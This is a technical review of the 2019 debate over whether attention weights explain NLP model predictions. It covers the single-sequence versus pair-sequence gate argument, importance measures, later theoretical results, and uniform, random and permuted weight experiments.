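# Whether attention weights explain model outputs: single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks in NLP

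## Attention weights and the two kinds of task

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines a list of vectors into a single vector by taking a weighted sum. The weights in this sum, called attention weights, are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In natural language processing (NLP), each vector usually represents a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Because each token has a weight, researchers can easily print a text with the heavily weighted words shaded darker, and many have offered these heatmaps as explanations of a model's output.

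Researchers began to dispute this practice in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights largely fail to explain what a model does. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) then argued that the weights explain the output when a model relates two texts or translates one into another, but not when it classifies a single text, such as a film review. Both sides mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models.

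### How a sentence becomes a prediction

A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative might receive the review "The acting was superb". The model first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden vectors that also reflect the surrounding words. A recurrent encoder does this one word at a time, computing each hidden vector from the current word and the previous hidden vector. The hidden vector for "superb" therefore contains some information about "The acting was".

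Most of the models in the dispute are bidirectional, meaning that a second network reads the sentence from last word to first and the encoder joins the two vectors for each word into one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), who introduced this form of attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, chose this design so that each word's vector would summarise the words on both sides of it, with most emphasis on its neighbours. For the example, the encoder produces four hidden vectors, *h*₁ to *h*₄. The vector for "acting" already contains some information about "superb", so a weight on "acting" is a weight on that position in the sentence and only partly on the word itself.

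The attention layer next computes a score for each hidden vector. Suppose the scores are 0, 1, −1 and 3. A function called softmax turns them into weights by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives roughly 0.04, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.83. The layer multiplies each hidden vector by its weight and adds up the results:

$$h_\alpha = 0.04\,h_1 + 0.11\,h_2 + 0.02\,h_3 + 0.83\,h_4$$

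This one vector goes to the classifier, a small final layer that outputs a probability for each label. A heatmap of the example would shade "superb" darkly and leave the rest pale. If all four weights had been 0.25, which is called uniform attention, the sum would have been a plain average, with no word weighted more than another.

### The query and the two formulas

A token's score depends on its hidden vector and on a second vector, the query. Vashishth and colleagues rest their claim on where the query comes from. For a single text, they compute the weight α of token *i* as follows:

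$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^{\top} c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^{\top} c)}$$

The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The matrix *W* and the vectors *b* and *c* are parameters. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every text. The vector *c* is the query, so the model scores every review against the same query. The weights still differ between reviews because the hidden vectors differ. Serrano and Smith (2019) used the same formula to study text classification in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, where they call *c* the "context vector". Some of their models apply the formula twice, first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences within a document.

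When there are two texts, *x* and *y*, each goes through its own encoder. The weights fall on the tokens of *x*, and the final hidden vector of *y* enters the score:

$$u_i = \tanh(W_1 h^{x}_i + W_2 h^{y}_{T_2}), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^{\top} c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^{\top} c)}$$

*T*₂ is the number of tokens in *y*, so the last hidden vector of *y* summarizes the whole second text. The formula still includes the parameter *c*, but the query is now this summary, which changes with every input. The two formulas differ in only one term, since the second replaces the constant *b* with a quantity that depends on *y*. The same *x* can therefore receive quite different weights when it is paired with a different *y*. Jain and Wallace had written a single general formula with a query *Q*, such as a question or a hypothesis, which Vashishth and colleagues split into these two cases.

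Another difference is that in the pair-sequence model, as Vashishth and colleagues describe it, the second text affects the output only through the attention weights. The classifier receives only the weighted sum of the vectors of *x*, so fixing the weights in advance cuts the second text off from the output. The same is true of the variant they borrow from earlier work on entailment, in which the encoder of *y* starts from the final state of the encoder of *x*.

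### Attention in translation

In the neural translation systems of the time, an encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector, word by word. Quality dropped as sentences grew longer, and Bahdanau and colleagues designed attention to address this. With attention, the encoder keeps one vector per source word, and the decoder takes a new weighted sum of them before producing each word of the translation. The query is the decoder's current state, a vector that reflects the words produced so far and the source material that went into them. A translation model therefore computes a set of weights for every word it outputs, while a classifier of the kind above computes only one set for a text.

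Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of the English phrase "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. The right French article depends on the noun after it, and their model placed weight on both "the" and "man" when it produced "l'". The researchers interpreted each weight as the probability that an output word is a translation of a particular source word. Vashishth and colleagues tested two scoring methods for translation, a small network like the one Bahdanau and colleagues used and a plain dot product of the decoder's state with each hidden vector.

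### The tasks and their datasets

Single-sequence tasks have one text as input. The main example is sentiment classification, for which researchers on both sides of the debate used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and IMDB. SST contains 10,662 sentences rated from 1 to 5; Jain and Wallace removed the neutral sentences and grouped the rest as positive or negative. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, which average 179 tokens, compared with 19 for SST sentences. Topic classification, such as deciding whether a news article is about business or world affairs, is also a single-sequence task.

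In pair-sequence tasks, the model receives two texts. In natural language inference (NLI), these are a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and leaves open "The man is famous". The standard dataset is SNLI, with 570,000 sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled. The model computes attention weights over the premise, using the hypothesis as the query.

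Question answering is the other pair-sequence task. The bAbI dataset consists of toy problems with a vocabulary of about 40 words. An easy problem might state that Mary went to the kitchen and John went to the garden, then ask where Mary is. Harder ones require the model to combine two or three statements. The CNN dataset is closer to ordinary reading. Its creators automatically generated fill-in-the-blank questions from news articles and anonymised the people and places. The model has to pick the missing person or place from a passage that averages 761 tokens. Jain and Wallace use the question as the query and place the attention weights on the passage. Vashishth and colleagues list the two texts in the opposite order, which would put the weights on the question, but they say they follow Jain and Wallace, so this is probably a mistake in the description.

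Translation is a generation task, since its output is itself a text. Vashishth and colleagues used three English–German datasets.

In their recurrent models, every single-sequence task uses the first formula and every pair-sequence task uses the second. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show whether a difference in results comes from the task or the formula.

### What the disputants meant by explanation

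According to Jain and Wallace, people who read a heatmap usually assume that the inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the model's output. Vashishth and colleagues adopted this as their definition of explanation. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the assumption holds, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and a different set of weights should produce a different output.

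Jain and Wallace illustrated the second with a negative film review. The trained model put much of its attention on the word "waste", which seems a sensible reason for a negative prediction. They then constructed another set of weights for the same review, concentrated on other words, including "was", and the prediction barely changed. In their view, "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

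Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the output, not how the encoder had produced those vectors from the words. A model could pass this test and still have a misleading heatmap over the words, because hidden vectors mix information from several words.

All of this concerns whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is whether the explanation convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave this distinction its standard form. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a system might include a separate component that is trained on human-written reasons to write out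 reasons for each decision. Its output would probably be plausible, but nothing in the training would make it faithful.

In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it gives the judge no reason for doubt. They concluded that human opinions about an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness.

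They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which might vary between models and tasks. They suggested that a method could be faithful for film-review sentiment but unfaithful for some question-answering task. This hypothetical example, which they did not test, reverses the order that Vashishth and colleagues proposed.

### Measuring importance without the weights

To check attention weights, researchers need an importance measure, a score of how much each token matters that they can obtain without reading the weights. Two such measures were central to the dispute.

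Gradient importance measures how much the output changes when the input at one token changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights held fixed, so it captures a token's effect through the hidden vectors and ignores its effect on the weights.

Leave-one-out importance is more direct. It is the change in the output when a token is deleted and the model is run again. Jain and Wallace measured this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of "negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance is 0.3. They regarded both measures as reasonable standards with clear meanings, not as the truth about a model.

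Attention weights and importance scores are on different scales, so researchers compare how each ranks the tokens. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the number of token pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example review, the ranking by attention was "superb", "acting", "The", "was". If the ranking by leave-one-out importance swapped the last two, five of the six pairs would agree and one would not, so τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no correspondence and −1 means opposite rankings.

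### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace tested recurrent models on text classification, NLI and question answering, and found that neither of their two expectations held consistently. They left out translation because they thought interpretability mattered more often in classification. Serrano and Smith independently concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a "fail-safe indicator". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that a heatmap offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second set of weights that gives the same output does not refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, detached from the trained layers that normally compute them, but they accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with other measures.

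Other researchers had meanwhile found that attention weights follow the structure of language. In the transformers they studied, each token has its own query and therefore its own set of weights over the other tokens, which is called self-attention. Each transformer layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a transformer that Google researchers had trained on large amounts of English text. They found that some heads specialise. In one head, a direct object gives its largest weight to its verb in about 87 per cent of cases. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that attention in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, aligns with grammatical relations most strongly in the middle layers.

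*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) confirmed that some heads track single types of grammatical relation, but found none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. Knowing that a head tracks direct objects helps explain the model in general, which is different from explaining why it called a particular review negative. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of explanation global and the second local, and notes that the debate over attention is mainly about local explanations.

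Vashishth and colleagues aimed to show that both sets of findings were right. They pointed out that the evidence against attention as an explanation came mostly from text classification. In single-sequence tasks, they claim, attention under the first formula amounts to a gate, a learned multiplier that scales a signal, and its weights do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. In pair-sequence and generation tasks, attention does not reduce to a gate, and its weights are interpretable and correlate with importance measures.

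They also state the condition without mentioning tasks, saying that attention weights are interpretable when they are "computed using two vectors which are both functions of the input". The final hidden vector of a second text and the state of a decoder meet this condition, but the fixed query *c* does not. Self-attention meets it even when the input is a single text, because its queries come from the text's own tokens, and Vashishth and colleagues accept that their gate argument does not apply there. The two versions of the claim agree for recurrent models but differ for a transformer that classifies a single review, where the weights are interpretable only under the version based on vectors.

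## The formal argument that attention in classification is a gate

Vashishth and colleagues base the single-sequence half of their claim on a short proof (Proposition 4.1) that attention with a fixed query amounts to "a gating unit in the network".

### The gated unit and the proof

The gating unit they have in mind comes from language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, built a language model without recurrence, in which each layer computes the following:

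$$h(X) = (X * W + b) \otimes \sigma(X * V + c)$$

Here *X* contains one vector per word, and the star combines each word's vector with those of a few words before it. *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are learned parameters, unrelated to those with the same letters in the attention formulas. The left-hand bracket is the signal. The right-hand bracket produces a score for every number in the signal, and the sigmoid σ turns each score into a gate between 0 and 1. ⊗ multiplies each number in the signal by its gate, so a gate close to 0 blocks the number and a gate close to 1 lets it through almost unchanged.

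Vashishth and colleagues write this unit more generally as *f*(*X*) ⊙ σ(*g*(*X*)), where *f* produces the signal, *g* produces the scores and ⊙ is again number-by-number multiplication. To get from there to attention, they let *f* return its input unchanged, so that the signal is simply the encoder's hidden vectors. They let *g* be the attention score from the single-text formula, *c*ᵀ tanh(*WX* + *b*). Finally, they replace the sigmoid with a softmax:

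$$h(X) = X \odot \mathrm{softmax}\left(c^{\top}\tanh(WX + b)\right)$$

This multiplies each hidden vector by its attention weight, as an attention layer does before summing the vectors. The proof ends here, without covering the sum.

They conclude that the weights in single-sequence tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and therefore do not explain the prediction. They think this explains the negative results of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith. It would also explain why altering the weights slightly lowers a classifier's accuracy, since a damaged gate works less well. For pair-sequence and generation tasks, they say the reduction to a gate fails because the weights also depend on a second text or on the decoder's state. Bibal and colleagues later presented the argument as a finding in their survey, without examining the proof.

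This conclusion depends on two claims, that attention with a fixed query is a gate and that a gate's weights explain nothing. The proof addresses only the first claim.

### Sigmoid gates and softmax weights

Replacing the unit's sigmoid with a softmax makes each word's weight depend on the other words' scores as well as its own. In the earlier example, "The acting was superb", the four words had scores of 0, 1, −1 and 3, which softmax turned into weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.83. A sigmoid would turn them into gates of 0.50, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.95. Suppose the score for "acting" rises from 1 to 3. The sigmoid gate for "superb" stays at 0.95, but its softmax weight drops from 0.83 to 0.48 because the weights must add up to 1. If instead all four scores fall by 5, every sigmoid gate closes to 0.12 or less, while the softmax weights do not change.

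The tutorial *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) uses this property to distinguish attention from gating. Both multiply a signal, but only attention is normalised, so it often has a single focus, whereas gates can all open or close together. By this criterion, the unit in the proof is a case of attention because it uses a softmax, but Vashishth and colleagues conclude that it is a gate.

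Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, give a small example of the difference between softmax attention and sigmoid gates. In the three-word text "is this progress", every word had a negative attention score, so sigmoid gates would all have been less than half open. Softmax still gave "progress" a large weight because its score was the highest of the three.

Designers of transformers have run into the same limitation. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that softmax attention cannot output nothing, and some recent designs therefore apply a sigmoid gate to the result of the softmax. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), this gate lets an attention head suppress its output directly, without placing its weight on an uninformative token. Like the gates of Dauphin and colleagues, it also acts on each feature of a vector separately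 (*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, 2026), whereas an attention weight scales a token's whole vector by one number.

It is still possible to write a softmax weight as a sigmoid. If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, simple algebra gives:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma\Big(s_i - \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_j}\Big)$$

Each weight is then a sigmoid gate whose threshold depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Attention in a classifier is therefore a gate in the loose sense of a learned multiplier. But the same algebra applies to NLI and translation models, which also use a softmax to give each token a single weight. The choice between sigmoid and softmax therefore cannot distinguish single-sequence tasks from pair-sequence tasks.

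### Holding the second text fixed

That leaves the second text, which is the reason Vashishth and colleagues give for exempting pair-sequence tasks. The derivation below is not in their paper, but it uses only their two formulas. Suppose an NLI model receives many different premises *x*, always with the same hypothesis *y*, such as "A man is making music". The hypothesis enters the scores only through the vector *W*₂*h*ʸ, which is now constant. Writing *b*ʸ for this vector gives:

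$$u_i = \tanh(W_1 h^{x}_i + W_2 h^{y}_{T_2}) = \tanh(W_1 h^{x}_i + b^{y}), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^{\top} c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^{\top} c)}$$

This is the single-text formula with *W*₁ in place of *W* and *b*ʸ in place of *b*, so the proof of Proposition 4.1 applies line by line. For any given hypothesis, attention over the premise is therefore a gate in the same sense that attention over a film review is.

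A heatmap is meant to explain a single prediction, and each prediction in SNLI involves one particular hypothesis, so attention acts as a gate there too. If being a gate were enough to make the weights meaningless, they would be meaningless for every pair of texts in SNLI, which contradicts the claim that they are meaningful in pair-sequence tasks.

The same reasoning covers the other models they studied. In the variant where the encoder of *y* starts from the final state of the encoder of *x*, the vector for *y* changes with the premise, but for any one pair the model still adds the same vector to every token's term. In translation, the decoder's state changes from one output word to the next, but it is the same for all source words while the model produces a given output word.

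The formal difference is therefore whether the query changes from one input to the next. Vashishth and colleagues divide by task, but this difference more closely matches the condition in their list of contributions that both vectors must be functions of the input.

Even this condition does not distinguish gates from attention. The tutorial for neuroscientists gives the gates of the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, the form σ(*Wx*ₜ + *Ur*ₜ₋₁ + *b*), where *x*ₜ is the current input and *r*ₜ₋₁ is the network's previous state. Both vectors are functions of the text. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) describes a transformer's query as an output gate because it controls which stored information the model retrieves. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023), recurrent networks built from gates learned to reproduce a simplified form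 of self-attention.

A changing query probably affects how much a model needs its attention layer. When the query is fixed, an encoder that processes the whole review could learn to scale its vectors itself, which would make the attention layer largely unnecessary. The premise encoder in an NLI model never receives the hypothesis, so it cannot scale its vectors to suit each hypothesis. This may be why fixing the weights reduces accuracy much less in a classifier than in an NLI model. But a model can still use its attention weights in a given prediction even if it could do without them.

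### What a gate can explain

It is also doubtful that attention explains nothing just because it is a gate, though this objection rests on the formula alone, not on an experiment. If a gate shuts out a vector, that vector has no effect on the weighted sum, which is a fact about how the model arrived at its output. Dauphin and colleagues considered gates useful because they let a model select the words or features relevant to the prediction.

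Vashishth and colleagues give the example of the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which the words "great", "too" and "bad" received the highest weights. They regard this as evidence of gating, since the model put weight on words for both kinds of sentiment. The heatmap is still a partial explanation, because it shows which positions supplied most of what the classifier received. It does not show that "great" and "bad" pushed the prediction in opposite directions, or which of them pushed harder.

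A closed gate is also more informative than an open one. A vector with a weight near 0 contributes almost nothing unless it is extremely long. A weight of 0.8 lets most of the vector through, but the vector's contribution also depends on its length and on what the classifier does with it. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* cites earlier work for the point about length. In a recurrent model, information about a word can also reach the classifier through the vectors of neighbouring words, even if the word's own weight is zero.

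### Attention scores and polarity scores

Sun and Lu separated the weight from what the classifier does with the vector. They studied a classifier with two labels and a fixed query *V*, and defined two scores for each token:

$$a_j = \frac{h_j^{\top} V}{\lambda}, \qquad s_j = h_j^{\top} W$$

The attention score *a*ⱼ is the number that softmax turns into a weight. The scaling factor λ is a constant that the researchers choose before training. The polarity score *s*ⱼ measures how strongly the final layer, with its parameters *W*, takes the token as a sign of the positive label (above zero) or the negative label (below zero). The model's output is the sum of the polarity scores, each multiplied by its attention weight:

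$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$$

Suppose the words of "The acting was superb" have polarity scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 3. With the earlier weights, the output is about 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.93 for "positive". With uniform weights, the output is 0.9 and the probability is 0.71. The label is "positive" either way, and no set of weights could make it negative, because no score is below zero. Attention can therefore have little effect on the label just because most words in a review have polarity scores of the same sign.

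Sun and Lu then analyzed how training changes the two scores. They made strong assumptions: word embeddings go into the attention layer with no encoder in between, the dataset is balanced and symmetric, and every word is positive, negative or neutral. Positive and negative words appear often, but only in texts with the same label, while neutral words appear evenly in both kinds of text. Under these assumptions, they worked out which way each training step moves the scores when the model is close to a minimum of its error. The analysis describes tendencies and does not guarantee an outcome.

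They found that polarity scores tend to rise for positive words, fall for negative words, and stay near zero for neutral words. The attention scores are less predictable. Part of each update raises the scores of both positive and negative words, which is what a reader of heatmaps would hope for. Another part moves their scores in opposite directions, and it matters more when λ is large. If this second part dominates, words that are decisive for one label can end up with low attention scores.

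The experiments agreed with the analysis. With vectors of 100 numbers and λ at its usual value of 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words on SST, on IMDB and on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Raising λ to 100 on SST gave positive words lower scores than neutral ones, but accuracy only fell from 82.2 to 81.2 per cent. With λ at 10,000, the weights were almost uniform, and accuracy on IMDB was 89.3 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent at the usual setting. At these larger values, the predictions depended mainly on the polarity scores. A training penalty that kept *V* and *W* from aligning restored the expected pattern of attention scores at large λ, but did not significantly improve accuracy.

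These models all classify a single text with a fixed query, so the gate argument leads to the same conclusion for each of them. But in practice, the weights identified the decisive words at one setting of λ and missed many of them at another.

### Proofs that the query finds the important words

Later theoretical work gives conditions under which a fixed query does find the right words. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, analysed almost the same model. The query is the embedding of a special classification token, the same for every text, and there is again no encoder. They proved that a single training step moves each word's embedding along the direction the output layer uses. The shift is roughly proportional to how many more times the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones, divided by the total number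 of tokens.

They then froze the embeddings and trained only the query. For this part, they assumed that every text contains exactly one decisive word, which occurs with only one label, and that all its other words occur equally often with both. Under this assumption, the query grows without limit during training, so the softmax puts more and more of the weight on the highest-scoring words. If the query settles on a direction, then with high probability the decisive word is among the highest-scoring words in each text. An irrelevant word can tie with it unless a further condition holds. A two-layer attention model showed a similar pattern on IMDB and Yelp reviews, which do not meet the assumption.

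*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) reaches a related result for another simple classifier. With enough training data, the learned query points almost exactly at the informative signal after two training steps.

These results contradict the general claim that weights under a fixed query cannot reflect the basis of a prediction. They do not show that the 2019 heatmaps were reliable, because real reviews rarely contain exactly one decisive word and the disputed models had recurrent encoders, which the theorems do not cover.

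### Comparison with gradients and LIME

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for the explanations that two other methods produce for an attention classifier. The model resembles a transformer with one layer and one or more heads. The attention layer adds up the tokens' value vectors *v*, and a separate key vector for each token determines its score. The query comes from a classification token at the start of the text. Because the model has only one layer, this query is the same for every text, and the model's attention is the single-sequence kind.

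The first method is the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding *e*ₜ. For a model with one head, they proved:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^{\top} q$$

*W*ᵥ and *W*ₖ turn embeddings into values and keys, *W*ₗ is the final layer, *q* is the query and *d* is its length. The first term is the token's effect through its value vector, and the second is its effect through the attention weights. Both terms contain the token's weight αₜ as a factor, so in this model a token with zero weight has zero gradient. This supports the view that a closed gate is informative.

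When the gate is open, the gradient also depends on the rest of the formula. If a token's value vector is close to the weighted average, the second term disappears and the gradient is the weight multiplied by parameters of the value and output layers. These parameters can make a token's contribution negative, whereas attention weights are never negative. The formula explains some correlation between weights and gradients, but Lopardo and colleagues caution that this may not hold for deeper models.

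The second method, LIME, removes random sets of words from a text, runs the model on each altered version and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficient of each word in the linear model serves as its importance. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for a word at position *t* in a one-head model, this coefficient is approximately:

$$\beta \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}\right)$$

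The symbols with *h* belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a removed word, so the coefficient compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's at the same position. The theorem assumes a long text in which no word occurs twice, an even longer maximum text length, and limits on the size of the values and scores. In experiments, the approximation also worked for texts of a few dozen tokens and for texts with repeated words.

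Both formulas multiply the attention weight by *W*ₗ*v*ₜ, which plays the same role as Sun and Lu's polarity score. If *W*ₗ*v*ₜ is zero, the token's value contributes nothing to the final layer's output, however large its attention weight. In one review, all the methods compared gave the word "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and a variant of the gradient marked it as negative. Attention was the only method to rank "popular" highest. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights alone, although they consider no method fully satisfactory. Their proofs cover one layer without the additional non-linear steps of a real transformer.

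The same factor is missing for pairs of texts. In the pair-sequence model, the classifier also receives a weighted sum of the premise's token vectors. If the classifier is linear, its score for "entailment" is again the sum of each token's weight multiplied by a score for that token, and its score for "contradiction" uses the same weights with different token scores. A large weight on "guitar" therefore does not show whether the word counted for or against entailment.

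## Experiments that replace or shuffle the weights

Changing a trained model's attention weights and running it again shows how much its output depends on them. Vashishth and colleagues did this for single-sequence, pair-sequence and translation models, and the results are the main experimental support for their claim. Training with uniform weights lowered the accuracy of single-sequence classifiers by at most one point, while the scores of pair-sequence and translation models fell by about half on average.

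### Uniform, random and permuted weights

Besides uniform weights, the researchers tested random and permuted ones. For random weights, they drew a number between 0 and 1 for each token and rescaled the numbers to add up to 1. For permuted weights, they shuffled the model's computed weights among the tokens, so a text with one very large weight still had one, usually on a different word.

They tested uniform and random weights under two conditions. In one, they used the altered weights during both training and inference (when the trained model makes predictions), so the rest of the model could adapt to them. In the other, they trained the model with ordinary attention and replaced its attention weights only at inference. They shuffled weights only at inference because TensorFlow, the software they used, could not train a model through a shuffling step.

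The table shows results for models that use the attention of Bahdanau and colleagues. Yelp consists of reviews with ratings, MultiNLI is an NLI dataset covering several genres, and Multi30k and News Commentary are translation datasets. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in translation, where BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns give the change in points.

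| Dataset | Kind of task | Score with learned weights | Uniform in training and inference | Uniform in inference only | Permuted in inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | single | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| AG News | single | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB | single | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp | single | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | pair | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
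| MultiNLI | pair | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | pair | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | pair | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k | translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | translation (BLEU) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

In these models, random weights had almost the same effect as uniform ones. Vashishth and colleagues also tested a second design for each kind of task and found the same pattern. One was a hierarchical classifier with attention over words and then over sentences. Its accuracy on IMDB was 0.2 points higher when trained with uniform weights than with learned ones.

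Vashishth and colleagues state that uniform weights in both phases reduced performance by an average of 0.1 per cent in single-sequence tasks, 49.5 per cent in pair-sequence tasks and 51.2 per cent in translation, relative to the original scores. The single-sequence figure does not match their results. Dividing each loss by the original accuracy and averaging over the eight classifiers gives about 0.6 per cent. The other two figures are close to what their results imply, and the single-sequence error is too small to affect the comparison.

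The scores also differ in how far they can fall. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing is right about half the time, and the IMDB classifier could lose at most 41 points. SNLI has three labels that are about equally common, so guessing is right about 33 per cent of the time. With uniform weights in both phases, the IMDB classifier lost 2 per cent of its advantage over guessing, while the SNLI model lost about 99 per cent of its advantage.

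### Altering the weights before and after training

Training a model with uniform weights tests whether the task requires selective attention. IMDB hardly requires it, since a classifier trained this way still scored 89.9. Replacing the weights after training tests whether a particular model relies on its learned weights. The IMDB classifier relied on them somewhat, since replacing them lowered its score by 6.3 points, or about 15 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

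Vashishth and colleagues explain that training a model with altered weights makes it more robust to them. Their conclusion that altering the weights has little effect on text classification fits SST and AG News, where no alteration lowered accuracy by as much as two points, but not Yelp. Permuting the weights on Yelp lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 7.8 points and the hierarchical one's by 10.7 points, or about a sixth. Their statement that permuting the weights in single-sequence tasks "does not change the prediction of the model" is therefore too strong.

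Text length may account for some of this variation. AG News articles average 36 tokens, and SST sentences are even shorter. The Yelp reviews that Serrano and Smith used average 125 words, and IMDB reviews are even longer. In a long review, uniform or permuted weights probably put more of the total attention on words unrelated to the rating.

Losses from changing the weights only at inference are also harder to interpret. During training, the classifier mostly receives sums in which a few tokens dominate. If it then receives plain averages, some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar input rather than missing information. The effect could be large. On Multi30k, a translation model trained with uniform weights scored 20.9 BLEU, two-thirds of the original score, but one switched to uniform weights after training scored only 1.9.

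### Permuting the weights for individual texts

Accuracy only changes when a predicted label changes, so it misses smaller changes in the output. Jain and Wallace had already measured the change in the model's probabilities. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median total variation distance between the original and new outputs. For the negative review in which the attention focused on "waste", the median was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

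They compared these medians with the highest original weight in each text. In many texts, shuffling made almost no difference even though one word had a large weight. This may be partly because the hidden vectors of a recurrent encoder resemble one another, as *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues.

One exception among the single-sequence tasks was a dataset of hospital discharge summaries, where the model decides whether the patient has diabetes. Permuting the weights caused large changes in the output when the model had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of the disease and that the prediction changes sharply when the model gives them too little weight. Among the pair-sequence tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that random permutation changed the outputs considerably more for CNN questions.

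Vashishth and colleagues repeated this test on all three kinds of task. In single-sequence tasks, the output changed little even when one token had a weight between 0.75 and 1. The changes were much larger for text pairs and translation. However, the distance also depends on the number of possible outputs. When Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights that preserved the output, they allowed a distance of 0.01 in text classification but 0.05 in question answering, because small changes to many probabilities can add up to a large distance. A translation model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, so its distances are not directly comparable with those of a classifier with two labels. The difference in output size matters much less for NLI, which has only three labels.

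### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith set a weight to zero instead of moving it, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the final classification layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

For each text, they compared removing the item with the highest weight, *i*\*, with removing another item *r* that they chose at random. They measured the effect of each removal by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the original output *p* and the new output *q*. This is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 at most. The quantity of interest was:

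$$\Delta \mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{i^*\}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{r\}})$$

A positive value means that removing the highest-weighted item had the larger effect. The value was positive for the vast majority of texts, and most of the exceptions involved two items with similar weights. But many of the positive values were close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4.

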